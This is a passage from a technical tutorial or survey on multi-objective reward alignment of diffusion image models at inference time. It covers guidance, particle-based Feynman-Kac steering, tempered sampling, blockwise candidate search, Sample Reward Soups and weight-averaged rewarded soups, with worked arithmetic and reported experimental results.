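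Damping also does little to help guidance shift probability from one type of image to another. Suppose the base model produces two separate types equally often, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty from every image of one type. The exact tilt makes the penalised type rare. But the reward is flat within each type, so its gradient is zero and guidance leaves the split at 50:50. Generating n images and keeping the one with the highest reward yields the unpenalised type with probability 1 - 2^(-n), or 94% for four images.

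Dandapanthula and Boffi saw a similar pattern when they asked FLUX.1 for a diner with a neon sign that included the word "ECLIPSE". The reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the word was clearly readable. Guidance exploited the reward, damping improved the result slightly, and choosing the best of several images improved it a lot.

### Which steps to guide

The reward of a predicted clean image provides little information at early steps, when the prediction is still blurry. *DyMO* (Xie and Gong, 2024) adds that a preference reward applied too early can accidentally alter the layout. It therefore combines two objectives whose weights change during sampling. The first is a preference reward on the predicted image. The second uses attention maps, which show the image regions the network links to each word. A language model lists the objects in the prompt and their attributes,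 and this second objective favours maps in which each attribute overlaps its object and different objects stay apart.

On a scale from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 1, DyMO uses only the attention objective above 800 and only the preference reward below 500. In between, the attention objective has a weight of

```
1 - exp( -k * relative change in the predicted clean image since the last step )
```

where k is a constant, and the preference reward has the rest. The emphasis moves to preference as the prediction settles down. Xie and Gong report that DyMO outperformed its base models and other alignment methods on several measures.

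These weights depend on the stage of denoising, so they can't replace a user's preference weights. A developer could use both by replacing the single preference reward with the user's weighted sum of rewards. However, DyMO divides the summed gradient by the square of its length, so the step gets longer as the summed gradient gets shorter, and two gradients that almost cancel would cause a large step.

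Han, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Multi-Objective Diffusion Model for 3D Molecule Generation*, apply no guidance in the first 600 of 1,000 denoising steps. In the remaining steps, they use separate property predictors to guide a frozen diffusion model toward target values of two chemical properties. Guiding from the start made no significant difference to the errors, so skipping early guidance mainly saves time.

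They also approximated the exact correction more closely by scoring ten random variations of the predicted molecule and taking the log-average. For one pair of properties, this reduced the average errors to 361 and 228, from 472 and 396 when they scored only the single prediction. Across seven pairs, their method had the lowest error in 11 of 14 comparisons with two methods that need new training for each combination.

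Han and colleagues shift the predicted molecule according to the first property, then compute the gradient for the second property at the shifted molecule. Plain summing of the gradients gave larger errors than this method for nine of the ten properties they checked, and in the worst case the error more than doubled. This is some of the most direct evidence against plain summing, but it comes from molecules with numerical targets, and images may behave differently.

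ReNO, which Eyring and colleagues introduced in 2024, guides only the initial noise. It generates an image, computes the gradient of several weighted rewards with respect to that noise, adjusts the noise and generates again. ReNO therefore evaluates the rewards on a finished image instead of a blurred prediction. It has to backpropagate through the whole sampling process, which Xie and Gong describe as slow for ordinary samplers, so it works with generators that need only one step. Opposed gradients can still cancel, because the rewards share a single update.

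### Signs of failure and the need for gradients

The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while the picture gets worse. In the FLUX.1 examples, objects disappeared, one colour dominated the image, or natural colours washed out. Loss of variety is harder to spot because each picture may look fine by itself, so a developer should compare several guided images with unguided ones that start from the same noise.

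When several rewards are combined, raising one reward's weight can worsen the result for that same reward, so the effect of each weight is worth checking. Han and colleagues started with both weights at 1 and tried raising either one to 2 or 3. Every change increased the errors for both properties. Their weights don't have to sum to one, so raising one also strengthened the overall guidance, and overshoot is a plausible cause. But the weights do sum to one in Cheng and colleagues' baseline, and its ImageReward score on one set of prompts still fell from 0.02 to -0.41 as the weight on ImageReward rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

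Some failures occur because the targets contradict each other. Han and colleagues set targets for three molecular properties, one of which equals the difference between the other two. When they drew the three targets independently, so that no molecule could match them all, the errors were 479, 545 and 678. When the targets were consistent, the errors were 283, 392 and 255.

Gradient guidance doesn't work with a reward that lacks a usable gradient, such as JPEG compressibility, a person's rating or a score from a service that returns only a number. A developer can train a differentiable model to imitate such a reward, but *Distributional Multi-objective Black-box Optimization for Diffusion-model Inference-time Multi-Target Generation* (2025) points out that the imitation may be inaccurate, and guidance would then exploit its errors. The alternative is to search using only the reward values.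 Sun, Yang and colleagues do this for molecules in *Diffusion-based Evolutionary Optimization for 3D Multi-Objective Molecular Generation* (2025), combining a frozen diffusion model with evolutionary search.

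## Selecting among particles and candidate samples

Particle and search methods need only the values of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods extend to several rewards by combining them into one weighted reward. The formula is easy to change, but selecting strongly on several rewards can leave very few samples to choose from.

### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe a particle method called Feynman-Kac steering. With several rewards, it works like this:

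1. The sampler starts k particles from independent noise.
2. It denoises each particle for a number of steps, drawing fresh noise at every step.
3. It predicts the clean image behind each particle, scores the prediction with every reward model, and adds the scores using the preference weights.
4. It turns each weighted sum into a potential.
5. It draws k particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the potentials.
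6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the images are finished.

If four particles have potentials of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the fifth step produces on average two copies of the first particle, one of the second, and half a copy of each of the others. The copies start out identical but diverge because each receives its own noise.

Over a whole run, the potentials along a particle's path must multiply to the factor in the tilted distribution:

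```
product of all potentials = exp( lambda * r(x_0) ),   where lambda = 1/alpha
```

Resampling multiplies the probability of a path by its potentials. If their product is exp(lambda * r(x_0)), the finished images follow the tilted distribution, which is the base distribution times that factor. This is exact only as k goes to infinity, but it holds for any intermediate rewards the sampler uses. An inaccurate reward for a blurry prediction therefore doesn't bias the limit, whereas gradient guidance has no such guarantee.

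For several rewards, r is the weighted sum. The simplest valid potential at each check uses the change since the previous check:

```
potential = exp( lambda * sum over i of  w_i * ( r_i now - r_i at the previous check ) )
```

Multiplying the potentials cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final weighted reward, provided the reward before the first check counts as zero. Each additional reward multiplies the potential by one more factor.

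### Difference, max and sum schedules

Singhal and colleagues call this the difference schedule and compare it with two others. The max schedule uses the particle's highest combined reward so far, and the sum schedule uses the total of its combined rewards so far. Both apply a correction at the end, dividing exp(lambda * r(x_0)) by the product of all the earlier potentials.

Suppose a particle's combined reward is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 at three checks and 0.6 for the finished image. The exponents of its potentials, in units of lambda, are:

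| Schedule | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Finished image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Max | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | -0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | -1.7 | 0.6 |

All three totals are right, so all three schedules are exact in the limit of many particles. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering* (Hartman, Wallin and colleagues, 2026) lists the same final corrections but describes only the difference schedule as exact and the others as heuristics. With few particles, that description is closer to what happens. The max and sum schedules count early rewards several times, and the final correction can only reweight the particles that are left, not bring back one that the sampler discarded at the second check. If a developer leaves the correction out, the max and sum schedules tilt too strongly even with unlimited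 particles.

The max schedule needs care with several rewards, because the result can depend on whether the maximum is taken before or after combining them. Suppose a particle scores (1, 0) on two rewards at one check and (0, 1) at the next. With equal weights, its combined reward is 0.5 both times, so the maximum is 0.5. Taking the maximum of each reward separately and then combining them would give 1, although no single prediction scored well on both.

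In tests with ImageReward on Stable Diffusion models, Singhal and colleagues used four particles, a lambda of 10 and five resampling points in 100 steps. The max schedule gave the best prompt fidelity on every model. They treat ImageReward as ranging from -2 to 2, so once a particle reaches 2 its reward can't rise, and the difference schedule favours lower-reward particles that are still improving. But the max schedule left less variety among the particles. Hartman and colleagues saw the same trade-off in protein design, where max and sum gave high final rewards but quickly reduced diversity.

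The max schedule is reasonable for someone who needs one very good image. If the user cares about the balance between rewards across many images, the difference schedule is better because it doesn't count early scores repeatedly.

Singhal and colleagues mainly report the best of the final particles, which adds another round of selection. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.19 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 for choosing the best of four independent images. The human-preference score HPS, which the sampler did not use, rose from 0.245 to 0.263, compared with 0.265 for the best of four. Steering therefore outperformed best-of-four only on the reward that controlled the selection. A developer who wants to improve both rewards can include both in the potential.

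These image tests used one reward at a time. Hartman and colleagues came closer to testing several, because one of their protein rewards is a weighted sum of three terms, for the shares of helices, sheets and loops. They weighted the term for the desired structure four times as heavily as each of the others, and steering shifted the proteins towards that structure. But the three shares sum to one, so this is easier than combining three unrelated rewards.

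### Early scores and fresh noise

Hartman and colleagues also found that steering worked better when it began after the noisiest steps. Selecting particles by unreliable early rewards can commit them all to one design too soon. Their reward calculation involved random sampling, and averaging several evaluations of each particle raised the final reward with almost no loss of diversity.

Particle methods need a sampler that adds noise. If denoising is deterministic, copies of a particle stay identical, and every round of resampling reduces the number of distinct images. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, have this problem because they normally follow a deterministic path from noise to image. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) solves it by adding noise at each step and adjusting the direction of motion to compensate, so that the distribution at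 every noise level stays the same when there is no steering. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) also treats this noisy version as essential for particle methods.

Mark and colleagues regard all three schedules as designed to find high-reward regions, not to reproduce the whole tilted distribution. To reproduce the whole distribution, they recommend weaker selection early on, so that the sampler doesn't eliminate low-reward regions too soon.

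### How several rewards use up the particles

The effective share measures how many particles still matter after weighting:

```
effective share = ( sum of weights )^2 / ( k * sum of squared weights )
```

It is 100% when all the weights are equal and 1/k when one particle has all the weight. The potentials of 4, 2, 1 and 1 above give 64/(4 * 22), or 73%, equivalent to about three equally weighted particles out of four.

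Now suppose that the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The average weight is exp(m + v/2), and the average squared weight is exp(2m + 2v). With many particles, the effective share is therefore

```
exp( 2m + v ) / exp( 2m + 2v ) = exp( -v )
```

If a reward has a variance of 1 across particles after multiplication by lambda, selecting on it alone leaves an effective share of exp(-1), or 37%. Adding a second, independent reward with the same scaled variance raises the total variance to 2 and lowers the share to 13.5%. The two rewards interfere with each other in that few particles do well enough on both to keep their weight.

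With preference weights of one half each, the variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and the share is 61%. This share is higher than with one reward only because the selection is weaker. For normally distributed rewards, the exact tilt raises each reward's average by its covariance with the log-weight, which is one standard deviation at full strength and half of one at half weight.

Correlation changes both numbers. For two such rewards, the variance of the log-weight is

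```
v = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 * w_1 * w_2 * correlation
```

| Weights | Correlation | v | Effective share | Rise in each reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one reward) | – | 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 13.5% | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 0.75 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | -0.5 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.25 |

Selection eliminates particles faster when the rewards agree, because they reinforce each other. When the rewards conflict, most particles remain because the weighted sum of the rewards barely varies, which leaves little basis for choosing between them. A high effective share of particles is therefore not enough to show success, and a developer should also check the gain in each reward.

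These shares assume many particles. To keep the equivalent of four equally weighted particles, a sampler would need about 7 particles at a share of 61%, 11 at 37% and 30 at 13.5%. With four particles and a share of 13.5%, the formula gives about half a particle, which in practice means one particle has nearly all the weight.

Resampling several times reduces the problem. If a total variance of 2 builds up in five equal, independent stages, each stage has a variance of 0.4 and leaves 67% of the particles effective. Fresh noise between stages makes the surviving copies differ again. Choosing among finished images applies the full variance of 2 in a single step.

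### Tempered particles

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, combine particles with reward gradients in a method called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, or DAS. It applies the reward gradually. At noise level t, the particles aim at the distribution

```
p_t(x_t) * exp( b_t * r( predicted x_0 ) / alpha )
```

where b_t rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This gradual increase is called tempering. Kim and colleagues set b to (1 + g)^n - 1 after n steps, up to a maximum of 1. With g = 0.008, b is about 0.17 after 20 steps and reaches 1 after about 90.

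This helps because halving the strength of the reward divides the variance of the log-weight by four. In the example with a variance of 2, this raises the effective share from 13.5% to 61% at the stage where the scores are least reliable.

At each step, DAS pushes every particle along the reward gradient, as guidance does, but multiplies the push by b. It then computes a weight for each particle from the change in the tempered reward since the last step and the probability of the move under the base model divided by its probability under the guided sampler. A particle that reached its position only because of a strong push therefore gets a lower weight. With enough particles, this weighting corrects the errors of plain guidance.

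*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that the guided move comes from an earlier particle method, the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, and that the tempering reduces the bias from poor early estimates. Kim and colleagues prove that DAS converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. They also prove that tempering never raises their upper bound on the sampling variance, but this doesn't show that it always lowers the variance itself.

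The practical evidence for tempering is fairly strong. Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by an aesthetic score and checked the results with ImageReward. Without tempering, ImageReward scores were low even with 32 particles, which suggests that the sampler was exploiting the aesthetic model. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both.

On a toy problem whose target distribution has several separate clusters, DAS covered them all, while fine-tuning missed some and guidance reached low rewards. DAS can do this because copying and discarding particles moves probability between clusters, even where the reward gradient is zero.

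For their experiment with two rewards, Kim and colleagues combined an aesthetic score with the text-match measure CLIPScore:

```
w * aesthetic score + (1 - w) * 20 * CLIPScore
```

The factor of 20 puts the two scores on similar scales. The plotted aesthetic scores lie between about 5 and 8 and the CLIPScores between about 0.2 and 0.4, so multiplying the CLIPScores by 20 widens their range from 0.2 to 4, close to the aesthetic range of 3. None of the seven values of w tested, from 0 to 1, required any training.

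DAS reached a better Pareto front than two rewarded soups made from LoRA adapters. Fine-tuning one model on the equally weighted sum of the rewards didn't improve on the soups' front. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS drew the dog whenever the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the soups left it out of some images. Changing the preference weights visibly changed the images, and DAS followed the prompt less closely only near the aesthetic end of the range.

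DAS needs reward gradients, unlike basic Feynman-Kac steering. For JPEG compressibility, Kim and colleagues therefore train a differentiable substitute on scores they collect during the process. Gradients can also improve Feynman-Kac steering. When Singhal and colleagues used them to propose each particle's next step, the ImageReward score with four particles rose from 0.90 to 1.29, but this required more computation.

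### Blockwise candidates

A simpler approach keeps only one partial sample and tries several ways to continue it. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, do this in blocks of B denoising steps:

1. From the current noisy image, the sampler runs N independent continuations, each B steps long.
2. It predicts the clean image at the end of each continuation and scores it.
3. It keeps the continuation with the highest score and discards the rest.
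4. It starts the next block from there.

If B equals the total number of steps, T, the method is ordinary best-of-N selection among finished images. If B is 1, it selects after every step, as the earlier method SVDD does.

The block length matters because a single step changes the image very little, so the candidates' predicted clean images are still nearly the same after one step. Longer blocks let the candidates diverge but leave fewer chances to select among them. With five blocks and four candidates per block, the sampler chooses one of 4^5 = 1,024 possible paths by scoring only 20 candidates.

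With M rewards, the sampler needs N * M * T/B reward queries per image. For 30 candidates, 50 steps, blocks of five steps and two rewards, that is 600 queries, compared with 3,000 if it selects after every step. Both cases require N * T = 1,500 denoising steps.

This procedure doesn't use alpha; N and B control how strongly the rewards affect the image. The sampler always takes the candidate with the highest score, so multiplying the whole weighted sum by ten doesn't change which one it selects. Singh and colleagues justify the procedure with results showing that best-of-N selection is nearly optimal for the trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model. These results don't show that preference weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give exactly the tilted distribution for those weights at some chosen alpha.

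Keeping a single continuation is also risky when rewards conflict. If the most attractive candidate in an early block has lost the orange colour, every later candidate descends from it, and the sampler may not recover the colour. Feynman-Kac steering can keep an orange particle alongside the attractive one for several rounds. Singh and colleagues tested CoDe with one guiding reward at a time, so the size of this risk is unknown.

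When the base model very rarely generates high-reward images, CoDe would need a large N. For rewards based on a reference image, such as a painting style, Singh and colleagues therefore start from a partly noised copy of the reference instead of pure noise. This helps with style but not with rewards that have no reference image.

### Sample Reward Soups

The methods described so far start again for every set of preference weights. *Sample Reward Soups* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this repetition for a user who wants to see results for many sets of weights. It estimates a gradient from reward values and shares it between samples with different weights.

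The basic tool is the search gradient. At each denoising step, the sampler takes the mean of the next draw, adds N random noises z_n to it, and scores the predicted clean image behind each noisy candidate. With d_t as the standard deviation of the draw, the update is

```
candidate_n     = mean + d_t * z_n
search gradient = ( 1 / (N * d_t) ) * sum over n of  r(candidate_n) * z_n
new mean        = mean + d_t^2 * search gradient
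```

The mean moves towards noises that led to high scores and away from noises that led to low scores. Suppose an image is a single number, and noises of 1, -1, 0.5 and -0.5 score 0.8, -0.6, 0.3 and -0.5. Multiplying each noise by its score and averaging the four products gives 1.8 / 4 = 0.45, so the mean moves up by 0.45 * d_t. The sampler then continues from the new mean without adding noise. For a real image, 30 candidates cover only a few of many thousands of directions, so each search gradient is a rough estimate.

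Sample Reward Soups applies this to L weightings of M rewards. M of the L samples each follow a single reward, and the other L - M follow mixtures:

1. All L samples start from the same noise.
2. For the first K steps, the sampler draws N candidates around each single-reward sample, scores them with that sample's own reward, and computes a search gradient.
3. It moves each mixed sample along the average of these M gradients, using that sample's preference weights. This needs no further reward queries.
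4. After step K, each mixed sample gets its own N candidates. The sampler scores them with all M rewards and uses the search gradient of the true weighted sum.

In the third step, the sampler also corrects for the distance between the samples by moving the mixed sample towards or away from each single-reward sample, in proportion to the average score of that sample's candidates. Yao and colleagues standardise the rewards. Standardising them within each group of N candidates makes the average zero, which removes the correction.

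### Why the samples have to overlap

At the first step, sharing gradients involves no approximation. All the samples have the same mean and use the same random noises, so they have the same candidates. The search gradient of a weighted sum is therefore the weighted sum of the search gradients.

Later, the samples move apart. A gradient measured around the aesthetic sample describes how to improve that picture, but the same change may do nothing for a mixed sample with a different layout. The standard deviation d_t also shrinks, so the clouds of candidates around the samples stop overlapping, and the sampler can no longer treat candidates drawn around one sample as if it had drawn them around another.

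Yao and colleagues measure this with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. For one dimension of the image, it is

```
exp( -(distance between the means)^2 / (8 * d_t^2) )
```

A distance of one standard deviation gives a coefficient of 0.88, and four gives 0.14. In the test with an aesthetic score and compressibility, more than half of the dimensions had a coefficient above 0.4 during roughly the first 20 of 50 steps, and the coefficients later fell towards zero. This pattern is the main reason for setting K to 20.

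The measurement gives only limited support for the choice of K. The overlap of two whole distributions is the product of the coefficients for all the dimensions, so a coefficient of 0.99 in each of 1,000 dimensions gives an overlap of about 0.00004. Yao and colleagues argue that looking at single dimensions is enough because the noise is independent in each one. But a reward model scores the whole image, so its response in one dimension can depend on the others. The experiments are better evidence that sharing gradients works.

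### Counting the reward queries

The ordinary weighted-sum method runs each of the L samples separately. A single-reward sample needs N queries at each of T steps, or NT in total. A mixed sample needs M times as many, because every candidate has to be scored by all M rewards. Adding these up gives

```
M * NT  +  (L - M) * NTM  =  NTM * (L - M + 1)
```

Sample Reward Soups makes no queries for the mixed samples during the first K steps, which saves NKM(L - M) queries. With N = 30, T = 50, M = 2, L = 11 and K = 20, the weighted-sum method makes 3,000 * 10 = 30,000 queries. Sample Reward Soups saves 30 * 20 * 2 * 9 = 10,800 of these, so it makes 19,200.

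| Rewards (M) | Weightings (L) | Weighted sum | Sample Reward Soups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15,000 | 10,200 | 32% |
| 2 | 11 | 30,000 | 19,200 | 36% |
| 3 | 13 | 49,500 | 31,500 | 36% |

As the number of weightings grows, the saving rises toward a limit of K/T, which is 40% here. The number of weightings grows quickly with the number of rewards. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. After step K, the method still needs full weighted-sum queries for every mixed point.

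Sharing gradients saves no queries for a user who wants only one balance between the rewards. The ordinary method needs NTM = 3,000 queries for one mixed sample with two rewards. Sharing gradients would also take 3,000, with 1,200 for the two single-reward samples during the first 20 steps and 1,800 for the mixed sample afterwards. It would also require denoising the two extra samples.

### What the savings and ablations show

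Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six weightings, measuring the hypervolume each reached with a given number of queries. For Sample Reward Soups, they kept N at 30 and varied K from 50 down to 10, which required 3,000 to 12,600 queries per prompt. For the weighted sum, they varied N from 6 to 26, which required 3,000 to 13,000.

Sample Reward Soups reached a comparable hypervolume with 1.8 times fewer queries when they paired the aesthetic score with compressibility or PickScore. With HPSv2, a human-preference score, the factor was about 2.7. (Its fronts also lay beyond those of weight-averaged models.)

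These factors are larger than the formula alone would give. At N = 30 and K = 20, six weightings need 15,000 queries with the weighted sum and 10,200 with shared gradients, a factor of only about 1.5. The rest of the advantage arises because the comparison cuts the weighted-sum method's budget by reducing N. Fewer candidates make its search gradients noisier at every step, which seems to do more harm than sharing good gradients in the early steps. A developer who has settled on 30 candidates should expect the smaller saving.

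Yao and colleagues tested how much sharing the method tolerates by varying K, with the aesthetic score and compressibility as rewards. Even at K = 50, where the mixed samples never use the true weighted sum, the method gave a reasonable range of trade-offs. Smaller values of K improved the front, and at K = 20 or below it came close to that of the full weighted-sum method. Raising the number of candidates, N, from 10 to 30 with K held at 30 also helped.

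A further test replaced the shared gradients in the first K steps with unguided denoising, then applied the usual weighted-sum steps. The fronts were clearly worse, so later guidance can't make up for the missing early gradients, even though early predictions are blurry. In the molecule experiments of Han and colleagues, by contrast, guiding the early steps made no significant difference. One plausible reason is that compressibility depends heavily on the overall layout and background, which the early steps largely determine.

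The number of candidates needed also depends on the prompt. With N = 20 candidates, the sampler made pictures of a snail much more compressible, but pictures of a hippopotamus improved little until N increased. Yao and colleagues suggest using more queries for difficult prompts, but their experiments use the same N for every prompt.

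## Interpolating the weights of separately tuned models

The samplers described so far need extra computation for every image. A rewarded soup, a weighted average of the parameters of models tuned on different rewards, moves this computation into training. It is a single network of the original size, so generating an image takes no longer than with the base model.

### The rewarded-soup recipe

The method of Rame and colleagues has four steps:

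1. Developers start from one base model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward, keeping the other training settings the same. This gives m sets of parameters, theta_1 to theta_m.
2. They or the user choose coefficients c_1 to c_m, which are non-negative and sum to one.
3. They average every parameter of the network with these coefficients.
4. They sample from the resulting network in the usual way.

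```
soup = c_1 * theta_1 + ... + c_m * theta_m
```

The simplest choice is to set the coefficients equal to the user's preference weights w. Developers can also try many sets of coefficients, generate validation samples with each soup, and keep the soup that scores best on the user's combined reward. Rame and colleagues tested both options on image captioning, with two measures of word overlap as rewards, and both came close to the best available soup. Validation takes longer, but it works with any rule for combining rewards, including one based on the worst shortfall from an ideal.

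Some users can't state their reward weights as numbers. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates these weights from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. It starts from a shared prior over reward weights, updates that prior after each choice, and derives the merging coefficients from the mean of the updated distribution.

### Two working hypotheses

There is no obvious reason why averaging the parameters of two neural networks should produce a working network, let alone a good compromise. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses. Let R_k(theta) be the average of reward k over images from the network with parameters theta. The first hypothesis, linear mode connectivity, is that for every reward k and every choice of coefficients,

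```
R_k( c_1 theta_1 + ... + c_m theta_m )  >=  c_1 R_k(theta_1) + ... + c_m R_k(theta_m)
```

The right-hand side is also the average reward from choosing one of the tuned models at random for each image, with probabilities c_1 to c_m. Linear mode connectivity therefore holds exactly when the soup does at least as well as this random choice on every reward, and a failure means that averaging the weights has damaged the network.

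The second hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that the soups cover the whole Pareto front, so that every optimal combination of average rewards comes from some soup. If this is true, then for any preference weights some soup maximises the weighted reward, though its coefficients may differ from those weights.

The second hypothesis is much stronger than the first, and the evidence supports it only approximately. Rame and colleagues compared soups of language models with many models, each trained on a different weighted sum of the rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. The soups scored 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, while the separately trained models scored 0.340 and 1.186. In captioning, the front improved when the soup also included a model trained on the equally weighted sum, so the original soups were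 not strictly Pareto-optimal.

### What quadratic rewards imply

The theoretical argument for soups treats each reward as a quadratic function of the parameters, which is reasonable if the tuned models stay close together. In the simplest case, the reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its best point:

```
R_i(theta) = R_i(theta_i) - h_i * ||theta - theta_i||^2
```

Here h_i is the curvature. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum w_1 R_1 + ... + w_m R_m to zero gives the best parameters for a user with weights w:

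```
best theta = ( w_1 h_1 theta_1 + ... + w_m h_m theta_m ) / ( w_1 h_1 + ... + w_m h_m )
```

This is a soup with coefficients proportional to w_i * h_i. If the first reward has ten times the curvature of the second, a user who weights them equally needs coefficients of 0.91 and 0.09. Setting the coefficients equal to the preference weights is optimal for every user only if the curvatures are equal. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its curvature by ten, so the reward-scale problem of the weighted sum can reappear here.

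The quadratic also predicts how much of each gain a soup keeps. With two models, the soup's first reward falls below its maximum by c_2^2 times the difference in that reward between the two tuned models. An even soup therefore keeps 75% of the difference on both rewards. When a model's coefficient is only 0.2, the soup still keeps 36% of the difference on that model's reward.

The argument weakens when the curvature differs between directions. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y. The first reward is highest at (0, 0) and falls by 10x^2 + y^2 away from it, while the second is highest at (1, 1) and falls by (x - 1)^2 + 10(y - 1)^2. With equal weights on the rewards, the best network has x = 1/11 and y = 10/11, which leaves each reward 0.91 below its maximum. But a soup of the two tuned models must have x = y, and the even soup leaves each reward 2.75 below its maximum. The even soup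 is therefore not Pareto optimal, since the best network scores higher on both rewards, although linear mode connectivity still holds because choosing between the two models at random would leave each reward 5.5 below its maximum on average.

Rame and colleagues bound this loss for two rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. If both rewards have the same gap between the two tuned models and the user weights them equally, the bound simplifies to

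```
loss in weighted reward  <=  gap * ( (M - 1) / (2 * (M + 1)) )^2
```

This is zero for M = 1, 3% of the gap for M = 2, and 17% for M = 10. The example above has M = 10 and reaches the bound exactly.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models that grade other models' answers. Training one model on both objectives can set the weights along each direction according to which objective has more curvature there, whereas merging moves them by the same fraction in every direction, even where one objective is flat and its model's weights have drifted without improving it. Joint training reached an average score of 90.4, while merges at three different coefficients reached between 81.3 and 86.6. A separate coefficient for each parameter would help in theory, but Rame and colleagues note that the curvature estimates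 this requires are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

### Why the models need a shared base

Networks trained from scratch usually can't be averaged, because many sets of parameters can compute the same function. Suppose a small network has two hidden units that multiply the input by 1 and -1. Swapping the units, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged. But if we average the original and swapped networks, both units multiply the input by 0, so the output no longer depends on the input.

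Fine-tuning from one base model largely avoids this, because each unit starts with the same role in every copy and training changes the parameters only slightly. Rame and colleagues mention that attempts to reorder the units of independently trained networks before averaging have had moderate success so far.

Longer training could move the copies' weights too far apart for interpolation to work. When Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summarisation and captioning, interpolation still worked well. They didn't test this on their image generator, so a developer who fine-tunes an image model heavily should measure the average rewards at a few points between the tuned models.

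### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

A first-order expansion helps explain why soups work. Let f(theta) be a network's output for a given input, let d = theta_2 - theta_1, and let the soup have coefficients 1 - c and c. The first model then lies at soup - c * d and the second at soup + (1 - c) * d. If g is the gradient of f at the soup, the two outputs are

```
f(theta_1) = f(soup) - c * (g · d)        + terms of order ||d||^2
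f(theta_2) = f(soup) + (1 - c) * (g · d)  + terms of order ||d||^2
```

Multiplying the first line by 1 - c and the second by c and adding them cancels the gradient terms:

```
(1 - c) * f(theta_1) + c * f(theta_2) = f(soup) + terms of order ||d||^2
```

Averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the models. For example, if f(theta) = theta^2 and two models at theta = 1 and 1.2 are weighted equally, the average of their predictions is 1.22 and the prediction from their averaged weights is 1.21, an error of 0.01. For models at 1 and 2, the values are 2.5 and 2.25, so the error is 0.25, which is 25 times as large for five times the distance.

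In a diffusion model, f is the noise predicted at one denoising step. The soup approximates the average of the tuned models' predictions with one network evaluation per step. Zhang and colleagues instead evaluate each model separately to combine their denoising distributions, which takes one evaluation per model at each step. The expansion covers only a single step. Small errors change the partly denoised image that the next step receives, so they can build up over a whole run.

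### The original image experiment

Rame and colleagues tested soups on a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model they had trained on an internal set of 300 million captioned images. The model was about as good as Stable Diffusion on standard measures of realism and text match. Their two aesthetic reward models were ava, trained on 250,000 rated photographs, and cafe, trained on 3,500 real-life and manga images.

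For each reward, they generated 10,000 images with the base model, using prompts from the captioned-image collection COCO, and discarded the lower-scoring half. They rescaled the remaining rewards to have a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1, and then fine-tuned the model to minimise

```
average of  rescaled reward(x_0) * || predicted noise - true noise ||^2
```

The fine-tuning is ordinary diffusion training, except that images with higher rewards count for more. It ran for 4,000 steps and adjusted about 10% of the parameters, mainly in the layers that connect the image to the prompt. The model didn't generate new images as it improved, so the tuning was milder than the usual loop of generating and scoring images.

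They evaluated each tuned model and soup on 1,000 images from held-out prompts, using the same starting noise for every model on each prompt. The soups' rewards lay above the straight line between those of the two tuned models, as linear mode connectivity requires. The soups also achieved a better trade-off between the two rewards than models trained on weighted sums of them. Their images were still coherent, as judged by measures of realism and text match.

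Tuning on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model tuned on cafe scored poorly on ava. Even so, giving the cafe model a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 produced a soup that beat the ava model on both rewards. The soup could not have scored higher on ava if the ava model had already maximized that reward, so part of the soup's advantage probably came from improving on imperfect training. Rame and colleagues suggest that weight averaging also reduces the random variation between training runs, which could explain why soups sometimes beat models trained directly on the weighted sum of the rewards.

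The soup did worse with a third reward, a detector that rates how likely an image is to be safe for work. The detector compares the image with a list of unsafe words. It tended to flag lower-quality images less often, which put it in conflict with the two aesthetic rewards. Training one model on all three rewards now gave higher scores than averaging three separate models.

This failure matters more for most users than the success with two rewards, because two aesthetic scores are likely to agree on many images, while prompt fidelity and aesthetics can conflict. Rame and colleagues found the same pattern in captioning. Soups outperformed weighted-sum training most when the rewards were similar, and did worse than it when one reward was METEOR, an outlier among their measures. They attribute this to conflicting rewards, which push the tuned models further apart and increase the differences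 in curvature that loosen the bound above.

### Using models trained on mixed rewards

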